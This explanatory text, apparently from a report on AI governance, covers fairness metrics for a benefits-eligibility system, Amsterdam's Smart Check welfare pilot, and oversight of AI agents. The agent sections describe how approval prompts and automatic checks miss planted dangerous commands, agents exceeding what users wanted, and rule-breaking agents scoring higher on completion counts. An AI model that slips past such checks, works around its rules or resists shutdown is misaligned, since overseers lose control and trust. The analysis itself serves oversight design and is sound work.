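The 2026 amendment to the AI Act replaced the permission in Article 10(5) for providers to process special categories of data with a broader one in a new Article 4a. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording. Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data as far as this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions, among them that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough,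 that no other party gets access, and that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

Deployers such as the benefits agency may now do the same under the same conditions. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the reason that deployers can also cause bias, and cite eligibility tools as an example of how bias can shut people out of public services. The agency could therefore ask some applicants about their ethnic origin, store the answers where caseworkers can't see them, and use them only to compare error rates. Article 4a expressly states that deployers are not obliged to do this.

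"Strictly necessary" is another phrase without a test. Davenport (2025), who convenes the responsible working group, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* why the European standards committee was leaving the older permission out of its work. The permission was conditional and not a requirement, there was little earlier practice to build on, and the committee did not know how to standardise "strictly necessary" or "cannot be effectively fulfilled". An agency that relies on Article 4a has to work out its own reasons and must record them.

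### Three definitions of fairness

To test for fairness, a team has to decide what should be equal. Suppose the agency divides its 10,000 monthly applicants into group A and a smaller group B, and knows the right answer in every case.

| Before caseworkers review anything | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Applicants who qualify | 5,785 | 2,315 |
| Recommended refusals | 1,260 | 740 |
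| Wrong recommended refusals | 45 | 55 |
| Share of applicants recommended for a grant | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Share of eligible applicants wrongly recommended for refusal | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Share of recommended refusals that are correct | 96.4% | 92.6% |

*Equal selection rates* means that the system recommends grants to the same share of each group. The rates here are 82.0% and 75.3%, a ratio of 0.92. A common test is the four-fifths rule, which uses the same 80% threshold as Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example. US federal agencies adopted the rule in guidelines in 1978 and generally regard a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The grant system would pass this test comfortably.

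*Equal error rates* means that, among people in the same situation, the system makes mistakes for about the same share of each group. The system wrongly recommends refusing 2.4% of eligible people in group B and 0.8% in group A, so this error is three times as likely for an eligible person in B. The opposite error, recommending a grant to someone who doesn't qualify, doesn't occur in either group. The gap of 1.6 percentage points (95% interval about 0.9 to 2.3) is too big to be chance.

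*Equal precision* means that a recommended refusal is equally likely to be right for each group. In group A, 3.6% of recommended refusals are wrong, compared with 7.4% in group B.

The same system passes one test and fails two. The four-fifths rule does not detect the problem because wrong refusals are a small part of all refusals. The ratio would fall to 0.8 only if wrong refusals in group B rose from 55 to 347. The system would then wrongly refuse 15% of the eligible people in B, compared with 0.8% of those in A, and would still just pass. A system that made no errors would have a ratio of 0.93, barely better than the present one, because a smaller share of applicants qualify in B than in A.

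These figures describe the system's recommendations. If caseworkers catch 80% of the mistakes in each group, nine people in A and 11 in B are wrongly refused each month. The agency then meets its limit of 20, but eligible people in B are still three times as likely as those in A to lose their benefit.

### Why the measures conflict

The company could improve its system's precision for group B. Suppose many of B's applicants have several jobs, and most of the extra mistakes come from the system counting one-off payments as salary. The company fixes this, and wrongly recommended refusals in B fall from 55 to about 25. Precision in B rises to 96.4%, the same as in A. But the system still wrongly recommends refusing 1.1% of eligible people in B, compared with 0.8% in A.

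The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relationship in 2017, in a paper on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A refusal counts as the positive result here. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of eligible people whom the system recommends refusing. PPV, the precision of the refusals, is the share of people recommended for refusal who are ineligible. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of ineligible people whom the system recommends for a grant, and p is the share of applicants who are ineligible.

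The formula can be derived by counting applicants. Out of N applicants, pN are ineligible, and the system correctly refuses pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong refusals by the (1 − p)N eligible applicants gives the formula.

At the agency FNR is zero. In group A there are 1,215 ineligible and 5,785 eligible applicants, so p/(1 − p) is 0.210. In group B it is 685/2,315, or 0.296. With equal precision, (1 − PPV)/PPV is 0.037 for both, and the results are

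A: 0.210 × 0.037 ≈ 0.8%

B: 0.296 × 0.037 ≈ 1.1%.

B has more refusals for each eligible person than A, so if the same share of refusals is wrong in both groups, a larger share of B's eligible people are wrongly refused. To equalise the risk to eligible people, the company would have to cut B's wrong refusals to 18, which would raise precision in B to 97.4%, above A's. As long as the groups differ in p and the system makes mistakes, precision and both error rates can't all be equal across the groups.

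Better information about applicants can reduce several fairness gaps together. When the company fixed the misread payments, the gap in precision disappeared, the gap in error rates shrank from 1.6 to 0.3 percentage points, and even the grant rates moved slightly closer together. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, compares fairness to whack-a-mole, in which less bias by one definition always means more by another. This trade-off appears when a team shifts the same number of mistakes between groups without making the system more accurate, but the mathematics doesn't imply that it always occurs.

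### Choosing a measure

Each measure fits a different kind of harm. For benefits, the worst outcome is that an entitled person doesn't get the money, so the agency should above all compare how often eligible people in each group miss out. Equal selection rates would be a poor target because the agency would have to either recommend a grant for 82% of group B, which would give money to at least 145 people who don't qualify, or refuse hundreds of people in group A who do.

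Selection rates are more useful where nobody can establish a right answer. A city that advertises free swimming lessons has no list of children who deserve to hear about them, so it can reasonably check whether the advertisement reaches the same share of families in every district. Selection rates are also useful when the answers recorded as right in the data are suspect. If the agency's experienced staff share a prejudice against group B, they will confirm many wrong refusals as correct, and B's error rate will look lower than it is. An unexplained gap in selection rates may then be the only visible sign of the problem.

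Precision matters most to the person who acts on the output. Caseworkers who have learned that one in 20 recommended refusals is wrong will trust the recommendations too much for group B, where one in 13 is wrong, and too little for group A. Telling them to treat B's applications differently would raise legal and moral problems. It is safer to tell them what causes the mistakes, such as one-off payments, and to have them check for those causes in every case.

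Whichever measure the agency picks, it also needs a limit on total errors, because the easiest way to equalise the error rates in the table would be to wrongly refuse another 92 people in group A. In addition to its limit of 20 errors a month, the agency could require that over any 12 months the share of eligible people who are wrongly refused is at most 1.5 times as high in one group as in another. The present ratio of three would break this rule, but the fix for one-off payments would lower it to about 1.4. The period needs to be 12 months because a difference as small as nine people against 11 could easily reverse in any single month.

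Like the limit of 20, the ratio of 1.5 is a value judgement that the head of the agency should make before anyone sees the results. Otherwise somebody will be tempted to report the four-fifths rule because the system passes it. Lawyers also have to be involved, because a system that meets the agency's chosen ratio may still discriminate unlawfully.

### What the bias standards ask for

Two documents could help the agency and its supplier turn all this into a procedure. The first is ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international technical specification from October 2024 on treating unwanted bias in systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number. CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) is the identical European edition. The specification covers the life of an AI system from first plans to disposal. At the start, a team identifies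 stakeholders and their needs, examines data sources, deals with procurement and sets acceptance criteria. Later it tests the data and the running system, and evaluates the system again when circumstances change. A further clause covers bias when several organisations share the work, as the agency and its supplier do.

Setting acceptance criteria at the start is sensible, because a supplier who has already built the system will argue for criteria that it meets. ISO/IEC (2024) accordingly lists procurement teams among its intended users. A team can find ways of measuring bias in an older technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027 from 2021. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) describes that report as dealing especially with decisions that people make with the help of AI.

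CEN approved TS 12791 for provisional application only, and it is initially valid for three years. After two years, from late 2026, the national standards bodies give their views on whether it can become a full European standard. *Standardised bias?*, a critique of the European standards process, points out that TS 12791 is a technical specification, not a standard. Following it creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

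The other document, prEN 18283, is meant to become a European standard in support of the Act. According to the abstract of DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), it contains requirements for assessing and treating bias from data or from algorithm design choices. DIN lists a draft dated November 2026, which may be a planned date, and no result of a public enquiry was available by early December. The last steps could go faster than usual. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025), the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 that delayed AI standards may skip the final formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive.

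In the abstract, the bias in question includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". An agency that specifies nothing may therefore get little protection from the standard. If it wants its supplier to test for a threefold difference in wrong refusals, it should write that into the contract.

The standard is also unlikely to choose between the measures of fairness. The June 2025 version of Davenport's outline had sections on examples of bias, on managing and assessing it, and on reducing it in raw data and in the labels people attach to data. Beside the heading "Measures of bias" he had added "help welcomed". Some critics would prefer that the committee not choose a measure, because they doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle political questions about equality. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence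 Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for Europe's equality bodies, has a chapter on whether standards will decide when AI is too biased. The agency can use the standards to organise its work and avoid missing a step, but it will probably have to choose its measure and its limit without them.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam went through most of these steps with a real welfare system and published enough for outsiders to follow what happened. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model that scored applications for social assistance and selected which ones to investigate. Caseworkers had previously done this screening by hand. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

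An investigation can be harsh, even though it isn't a refusal. Officials may ask for bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit them at home, and payments may be late. More than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a Pulitzer Center story by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

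The city chose a model whose reasoning people can inspect, and gave it 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. It trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. The model could learn any prejudice that had guided those investigations, and the city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" had been partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

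The city defined fairness using the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated the false positive share and three other measures for the first version of the model.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who is worse off |
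|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who did nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

By the last measure, which is the reverse of precision, the model was biased against Dutch people. The city rejected this measure because it considered it a measure of efficiency that ignored the effect on vulnerable groups. The choice between the middle two rows also mattered. By the city's measure, the false positive share, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the difference was 70%. The city's measure makes the gap look smaller because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants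 had been labelled investigation-worthy, about 60% compared with 47% of Dutch applicants, which left fewer who could be wrongly flagged. If prejudice had influenced those labels, the city's measure would have hidden part of its effect.

### What reweighting changed

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts investigate the flagged ones again, without consequences for the applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

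The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy applicants, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the rest. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it gave less weight to those with a Western nationality and more to the rest. This weakened the link in the training data between nationality and suspicion. In the next round of tests, Western and non-Western applicants had nearly the same false positive share.

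The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially after the repair. It also found that full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than others, were at a greater disadvantage than before. The city had not looked at parents. In internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the project manager, Paul de Koning, took the equal shares to mean the project could continue.

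### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the announcement in the Dutch Algorithm Register gave April to July. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare the two.

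| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The bias had returned and changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also referred more people for investigation than before, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted it.

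Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to the model's threshold. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56, which was too low for ordinary applicants because a far larger share of the people in the training data had been investigation-worthy. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has found a similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Chance may have contributed to the difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so there might be no real difference. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be hard to attribute to chance. Like a drug trial, a pilot needs a sample size calculation for each comparison it is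 meant to settle.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, though he and others on the project had hoped for about 12 more months to improve it. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

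### How defenders and critics read it

The project's defenders can point out that the safeguards worked, since the city defined fairness in advance, measured it, published its results and stopped when they were bad. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, thinks stopping was less cautious than it looks, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own tests had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

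This is a strong argument for testing caseworkers as thoroughly as software, but a weaker one for using Smart Check, which in the pilot showed the same kinds of bias as the caseworkers and led to more people being investigated.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected before the pilot that fairness can't be engineered in this way. Equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. The results for parents support his objection, since correcting for one characteristic made things worse for another. His objection is also harder to answer because the 1,600 applications include too few people in most of these combinations to measure differences in treatment. But the same is true when caseworkers decide, and then the city has no model to rerun on old cases.

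His other objection was that the city should not judge people by data about how others behaved in the past. No measure of fairness addresses that objection, or the main objections of the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefits recipients, advocates and others whom the city consulted from autumn 2021. The council got the city to reduce the number of variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) correctly credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm but omits its main advice, which was to end the experiment.

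At the council's figure of 3%, 1,600 applications would include 48 cases of fraud. A model that found all 48 and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other applicants would still send 78 honest people to the investigators. Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so the real ratio of correct to wrong flags was somewhat better, but making the shares equal across groups would not have reduced the number of people investigated without cause.

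Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kind of profiling the city considers justified. She and her colleagues learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. A council that hears about a system so late can argue about the results, but it can no longer decide whether the city should build the system or spend the money on more staff to talk to people.

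De Zwart would have preferred an algorithm that looks for residents who are entitled to social assistance but haven't applied. It would also make mistakes, possibly more about some groups than others, but the people it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter about a benefit rather than the home visit from an investigator that could follow a mistake by Smart Check.

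## Specifying oversight for AI agents

The benefits agency's AI system makes one recommendation per application. An AI agent works towards a goal in several steps and acts by using tools, such as a database search or an email program. Suppose the agency considers an agent that completes application files. For each application it would take about 20 actions, such as looking up income records, asking an employer for a payslip and updating the file.

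Overseers would have to judge the agent's actions as well as the finished file. The file may be correct even though the agent wrote to an employer and revealed that the applicant was claiming benefits, which nobody can undo. The chance of at least one mistake also grows with every action. If a file takes 20 actions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of files without a mistake.

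An action can also have effects that its name doesn't reveal. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user told a coding agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The agent ran that tool, which also replaced some of the project's source code with a comment. Anyone who checked only whether the command matched the request would have approved it.

Having caseworkers approve every action would overwhelm the agency. The agent would take 200,000 actions a month to process 10,000 applications. At 15 seconds each, approvals would take 833 hours, or 69 per caseworker, on top of the 28 hours each already spends reviewing recommended refusals. Nearly all the actions would be harmless, and someone who has approved several thousand database searches will hardly read the next one.

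### Whether the task needs an agent

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma propose in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (July 2026) that teams decide in writing whether a task needs an agent and what they are delegating to it. They think teams too often leave these decisions in prompts and tool settings, where nobody reviews them as requirements.

The team records the first decision in an Agency Justification Record, which it completes before choosing a design. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria. Arora and colleagues apply the criteria to two example systems, one that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital and one that comments on code changes.

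| Criterion | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the steps in advance | Yes, there are many exceptions | No, the steps are mostly known |
| The task requires interpreting unstructured information | Yes, such as clinical notes and insurers' letters | No, the rules are explicit |
| The task requires actions in several systems | Yes, such as patient records and insurers' portals | No, it only reads code |
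| People can check progress | Yes | Yes |
| The team can limit the harm | Yes, a clinician must sign off | Yes, a developer checks each comment |
| The agent has a measurable advantage over a simpler solution | Yes, if it meets a target set in advance | No, the expected gain is small |

The discharge system meets all six, so the team may build an agent. The code reviewer fails four, so a language model with a fixed prompt is enough. Keeping the record of the rejected agent is also useful, because someone may propose the same agent again a year later.

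Some conditions rule out an agent even if it meets the criteria. They include a fixed workflow that already performs adequately, outcomes that nobody can verify, and irreversible or high-stakes actions. Taken literally, the ban on high-stakes actions would exclude the discharge agent, since a wrong medication list can harm a patient. The example is consistent with the ban only if the ban applies just to the actions a team delegates to the agent, because a clinician still takes the most dangerous steps.

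The discharge agent's target is to reduce delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients, but 90 patients may be too few to show whether it succeeds. Suppose 30% of discharges used to involve a medication error and the agent lowers this to 24%. The 95% confidence interval for the new rate would be about 15% to 33%, which still includes the old rate.

The record could save the benefits agency a lot of work. Perhaps 8,000 of its 10,000 monthly applications need only the same few database searches, which ordinary software can do. If the agent handled just the 2,000 with missing or contradictory documents, it would take 40,000 actions a month.

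### What the agent may do

When the use of an agent is justified, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy. It covers the agent's purpose, authority, use of information and memory, coordination with people and other agents, assurance, and later changes. The part on authority sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Hospital discharge agent | Benefits agency's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it acts without review | Reads the patient's chart and compares medication lists | Looks up income records |
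| Advisory: it proposes, and a person must approve | Drafts discharge instructions for a clinician | Drafts a request to an employer |
| Prohibited: it never does this | Signs discharge orders, sends instructions to patients or changes standing medication orders | Refuses an application or changes an applicant's bank details |

The prohibited tier is the easiest to check. A tester can confirm, for example, that the agent's account has no permission to sign an order. Combinations of permitted actions are harder to cover. If the agency's agent may read medical certificates and draft emails, it could include a diagnosis in a draft to an employer. Arora and colleagues therefore want the policy to forbid conflicting combinations of tools and to require a check before any later step that changes something.

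The policy must also state when the agent stops. In the hospital example, the agent stops if chart data are missing after two hours, if a system is unavailable, or if a clinician overrides it. Arora and colleagues treat whether an agent should keep trying as a requirements decision, because an agent without a limit may continue long after it has stopped being useful.

Escalation rules determine when a person takes over. The hospital system has a coordinating agent and three specialist agents: one for medication, one for insurance and scheduling, and one for discharge instructions. If the specialist agents' results conflict, the coordinating agent must refer the conflict to a clinician rather than resolve it alone. If the coordinating agent exceeds a time limit, it hands the case and its context to the clinician on call. After every model upgrade, the hospital retests accuracy, the boundaries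 between tiers, and the escalation rules.

The example leaves gaps that a team would have to close. It requires escalation after "N attempts" without giving a number. It also counts the medication work as successful when the agent has resolved or escalated every discrepancy, so an agent that sent all of them to clinicians would meet this criterion without saving any time. Only the target for discharge delays might reveal the problem.

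Arora and colleagues present the record and the policy as a starting point. They consulted two senior practitioners but haven't yet tried either document on real projects, so it is unknown whether teams would keep the documents up to date or whether agents specified this way cause less harm.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). All the developers used coding agents for work, 12 of them daily. The researchers found four kinds of oversight work, two of which happen before the agent starts.

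In *a priori control*, developers set limits and give standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. In *co-planning*, they draft a plan with the agent and split the task into pieces small enough to test. *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in, which most developers rarely did. When an agent went off course, some found it easier to start again with a better prompt than to redirect it. They talked most about *post hoc review*, which means checking the finished work.

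Developers found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One spent a long time understanding a program just to change something like a font size. Each correction required another full review, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers choose efficient over perfect oversight, and describe four shortcuts.

Developers judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming it had done what the plan said. They accepted code that passed its tests. They skimmed summaries, explanations and lists of changes for anything odd. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer relied on it to ship a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and became more confident when the answers agreed.

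Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, because nobody can examine everything an agent does. Their argument is persuasive for some of the shortcuts. Passing a test is good evidence if a person has checked that the test covers what matters, which is why one developer wanted people to take full responsibility for tests. But if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Agreement between two agents is also weak evidence if they were built on similar models.

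The sample limits how far these findings apply. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, and most had generous budgets and early access to tools. They gave agents fairly small tasks, so monitoring was easier to skip. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the four kinds partly reflect the questions. The interviews also can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through.

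### What approval rates show

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cover far more people. By default, Claude Code used to request users' approval for each action that could change something. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

As with the caseworkers, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, so Anthropic also tested people with planted errors. During the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

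| Who checked the 1,053 dangerous commands | Blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automatic check | 937 | 89% |
| At least one of the two | 943 | 89.6% |

Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Those who had answered that many may have been quicker from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. But even early on, testers missed about five in six, which suggests that asking people less often would not be enough. People also need to see what an action would do. *Shall We Approve?* tests one way of showing this, in which software first runs the command in an isolated environment and then reports the effects. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes long, compared with 62.5 for the full record. The approver in that test was also software, so it is not yet known whether people would catch more errors with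 such reports.

Human approval added very little to the automatic check. Testers blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. A team would have expected them to block about 16 if it had assumed that the two safeguards worked independently and that people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the check missed.

The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic also benefits commercially from agents that run without interruption. Its automatic check did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what users wanted, missing 17%. Simon Willison, a software developer, agrees that constant approvals don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the planted commands still passed the check. The check also doesn't meet Gaube and colleagues' definition of an overseer, because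 no person makes the judgement. People still have to set its rules and examine what it allows.

Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. Many of these rejections were probably about preferences rather than danger, but people apparently do exercise judgement when the question is worth considering. The benefits agency could have caseworkers approve the agent's plan for a difficult file. The software should ask for new approval if the agent departs from the plan, so that caseworkers don't rely on the plan as a record of what happened.

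### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People also change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for new users.

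Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent. If they notice problems early and stop the agent before it does lasting harm, oversight has improved. But the same numbers could also arise if nobody checks actions beforehand, more goes wrong, and users interrupt once they see the damage.

Two teams can have the same interruption rate but differ in how many serious mistakes they stop in time. Suppose each team interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, a rate of 9%, and 20 of those turns contain a serious mistake. One team stops 16 of the mistakes in time, while the other stops four and discovers 16 too late.

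The reasons for interrupting are inconclusive. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched their agents closely, and they noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings steered new users towards approvals.

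Independent data also differ from Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. In *SWE-chat* (2026), it asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users corrected the agent after it had finished even more often than they interrupted it, and an interruption rate doesn't count those corrections. The agency should therefore log the reason for each interruption and whether it came before or after the first irreversible action.

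Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment with planted commands supports that view for routine actions, but it is a weaker argument against requiring approval for irreversible ones. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of nearly a million actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' software, although a Claude model did the classifying. Requiring approval for so few would cause little friction, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

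### Rules for organisations and rules for models

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a similar position in its guidance for organisations that use agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (May 2026 version). IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every workflow. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the approvals still work. It also suggests monitoring override rates and response times. Both are easy to log, but the override rate is no better a proxy with agents than it was with the caseworkers.

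IMDA distinguishes the actions an agent can take from its freedom to decide how to act. An organisation can therefore reduce risk without adding approvals, for example by letting the agent read a database but not change it. In a case study, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system controls where possible, because instructions in a prompt may fail.

The framework includes an example from Dayos, a Singapore company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests by itself, with biweekly audits of a sample. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's solution. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

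These tiers are almost the same as Arora and colleagues' and show that a company can run an agent this way. The case study reports that Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how many mistakes the audits found. The sorting is also debatable, because Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible even though someone whose access is withdrawn still knows what they have read.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct sets rules for the behaviour of the model itself. Microsoft published the draft, which covers its in-house models, on 14 September 2026 (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026) and is seeking feedback on it (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes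 Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The rule about failing is more specific than most oversight requirements, and a team can test it. The agency could give its agent 100 test tasks that it can't complete with its permissions and 100 that it can. The agent should stop and report the obstacle in every impossible task but not give up on the possible ones. If the agency counted only completed tasks, an agent that broke the rules would score higher than one that followed them. Even if the agent passed all 100 impossible tasks, its true violation rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

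Even if a model accepts shutdown, the product built on it needs a way to trigger shutdown. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that most agents let users stop them, but some lacked fine-grained controls, such as a way to stop one task while others continue. Training makes good behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, so the agency needs to limit the agent's permissions even if its supplier adopts a code like Microsoft's.

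### Measures for an agent

The agency can now set targets for its own agent. An action is gated if it waits for a person's approval.

| Measure | Possible target | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of irreversible actions gated | 100% | Whether anyone reads the request before approving it |
| Planted wrong actions caught | At least 80% | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |
| Time to halt | No action takes effect more than ten seconds after the stop order | How long the problem lasted before anyone noticed |
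| Escalations that proved necessary | At least 40% | Cases that the agent should have escalated but didn't |

The agency has to list the agent's irreversible actions before it can measure the share that are gated. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), sorts actions into 12 classes, largely by reversibility, from reading data to creating further agents. If the agency's list omits an irreversible action, the agency can report 100% while the agent performs that action without approval. A tester should therefore pick actions listed as reversible and try to undo them in a test system.

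Suppose the agent needs to send 2,000 messages a month to employers and other outsiders. If caseworkers must approve each message before it is sent, at two minutes each, the reviews take about 67 hours a month. If 40 of the messages are wrong and caseworkers catch 80% of them, eight wrong messages still go out. Under the same approval requirement, about 35 go out if caseworkers catch only the share that Anthropic's testers did.

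To detect reflexive approval, Hsu and colleagues measure how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject a proposal, and how many planted errors they catch. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as one that works without step-by-step approval, whatever its settings. The agency could adopt the same rule, which would stop it from citing an approval button as evidence of oversight.

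For time to halt, a tester should give the stop order at different points, including while messages are waiting to go out, and report the slowest result. The harm also depends on what happens before the order. If the agent takes r actions a minute, the number it takes after something goes wrong is

r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt).

An agent that takes 40,000 actions a month takes about four a minute during working hours. If caseworkers need 30 minutes to notice a fault and five to decide, the agent takes about 140 more actions in that time. Halting the agent in one second instead of ten would prevent less than one action, so the agency should work on noticing faults sooner. Hsu and colleagues also measure how long a person who takes over from an agent needs to gain competent control, which can be much longer than the time taken to answer an alert.

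An escalation is necessary if the person who receives it has to correct something or supply information that the agent couldn't get. Suppose the agent escalates 300 of its 2,000 applications, and 120 of those escalations (40%) prove necessary. At five minutes each, the other 180 take 15 hours, which the agency may consider reasonable for the sake of caution.

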